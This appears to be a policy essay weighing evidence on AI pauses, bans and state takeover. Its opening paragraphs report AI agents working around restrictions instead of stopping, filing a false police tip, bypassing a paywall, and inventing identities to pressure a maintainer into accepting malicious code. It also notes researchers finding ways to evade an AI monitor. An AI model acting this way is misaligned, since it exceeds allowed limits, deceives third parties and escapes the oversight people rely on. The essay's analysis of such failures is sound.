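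On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose website marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable".

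Bot Mutiny lists two further cases. During an internal statistics project, Claude got past a paywall to collect vote totals in Georgia, without accessing any individual voter's records. In a British government test, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Britain's AI Security Institute has found no evidence that this caused harm outside the test.

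These are real failures of control, which makes them better evidence than staged dilemmas in which models blackmail a fictional employee. But companies discovered and described most of them, so outsiders can't calculate how often they happen. When researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks, they found several ways for an agent to avoid it. OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began. It has since extended its monitoring, but earlier incidents may have gone unnoticed.

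The incidents also don't show what a much more capable system would do. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its assignment may stop once the assignment is over. People who fear an AI takeover expected incidents like these, but people who think developers have trained agents to put too much weight on finishing tasks might have expected them too. The incidents should therefore raise both groups' estimates of how often agents will evade restrictions, and raise their estimates of the risk of human extinction by much less.

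### How soon do experts expect superintelligence?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. His forecast does not include the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. Someone who accepts the forecast and thinks a superintelligence built next year would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe should put the risk from that route at about 3%, or at 20% if they think the chance would be 60%.

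Other forecasts point to rapid change too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. These dates are not independent, because the forecasters read the same company data and one another's work. OpenAI can also partly control whether it meets its target.

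Forecasters have recently been wrong in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*, while Naam calculates that the scenario's task horizons are more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google observe in their own work. Estimates of when superintelligence will arrive therefore depend heavily on which trend a forecaster extends.

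Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take an opposing view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They think AI will be transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's failure to get a single useful test design from the models is evidence for that chasm.

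They propose reforming institutions and making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, which would be useful whether or not superintelligence arrives soon. The argument about slow change applies well to hospitals, courts and factories. It is less reassuring about a loss of control that begins inside an AI company, because AI companies adopt their own products very quickly. By October, the average OpenAI researcher had agents doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work every day, eleven times as much as before. If open-ended judgement remains the bottleneck, those agents may still fall well short of superintelligence.

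### Would the measures reduce the risk?

There is little data on this question, but one measurement comes from OpenAI. In August, after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company required staff to run the model in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but computing for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. These percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

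This was one week at one company, and the rule was meant to protect a model rather than slow research, but it is still a useful warning for legislators. Chips that researchers cannot use for one purpose remain valuable for others, so a limit on one kind of model may mostly move work elsewhere. Legislators who want to reduce the total amount of work would need to limit that total.

OpenAI's two pauses provide some evidence that a developer can stop training, improve its safeguards and start again. Nobody can tell from them how much safer this made anyone, because no similar company carried on without a pause. No government has enforced a ban on superintelligence or taken over a frontier developer, so there is no direct evidence that either would reduce the risk. Safety research has reduced measured misbehaviour in current models, but it has not shown how much an extra billion dollars of public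 money would lower the chance of a catastrophe.

### Which parts of each case rest on judgement?

The evidence supports *a reversible pause* more than the other two measures. Capabilities are rising quickly, developers' controls have failed repeatedly, and researchers already have plenty of misbehaviour to study. If progress has doubled in speed, a one-year pause now would delay about as much progress as a two-year pause would have in 2024, which would increase both its benefits and its drawbacks.

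How much safer a year-long pause would make AI and whether other countries would keep to the agreement are still matters of judgement. OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks or less and needed no rival's consent, so they are better evidence for requiring companies to stop after a serious incident than for a year-long international pause. Supporters of a longer pause also have to assume that companies would use the time for safety work. The check that Anthropic dropped would have provided some of the missing information.

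*A permanent ban* requires the strongest assumptions about the danger. The incidents support the claim that developers cannot reliably keep today's agents within limits. The claim that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence rests on theory, and no experiment on existing models could establish it. Estimates of what people would lose under a ban are equally speculative, because they depend on what superintelligence would have achieved.

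METR's findings also make a ban look harder to enforce through chips alone. If something other than faster growth in training compute caused the acceleration at Anthropic, limiting the size of training runs would not have removed the cause. This supports Scher and colleagues' warning that governments would also have to control how people use existing models once AI can do much of the research. Nobody has tried to enforce such a rule across an industry.

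*A state takeover* has little support in the evidence from 2026. The redactions are a good reason for officials to see what companies know, but Congress can require disclosure without buying the companies. Mowshowitz repeats a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. If the government took ownership, it would have the same models, which would still get round restrictions, and the same incomplete monitoring.

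A government takeover would reduce the danger if officials were more willing than executives to stop development and if merging the companies ended their race. Both claims are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from simple models and history. The fear that the project's leaders would use it to seize power has not been tested directly either, because no government has yet had sole control of a frontier AI system.
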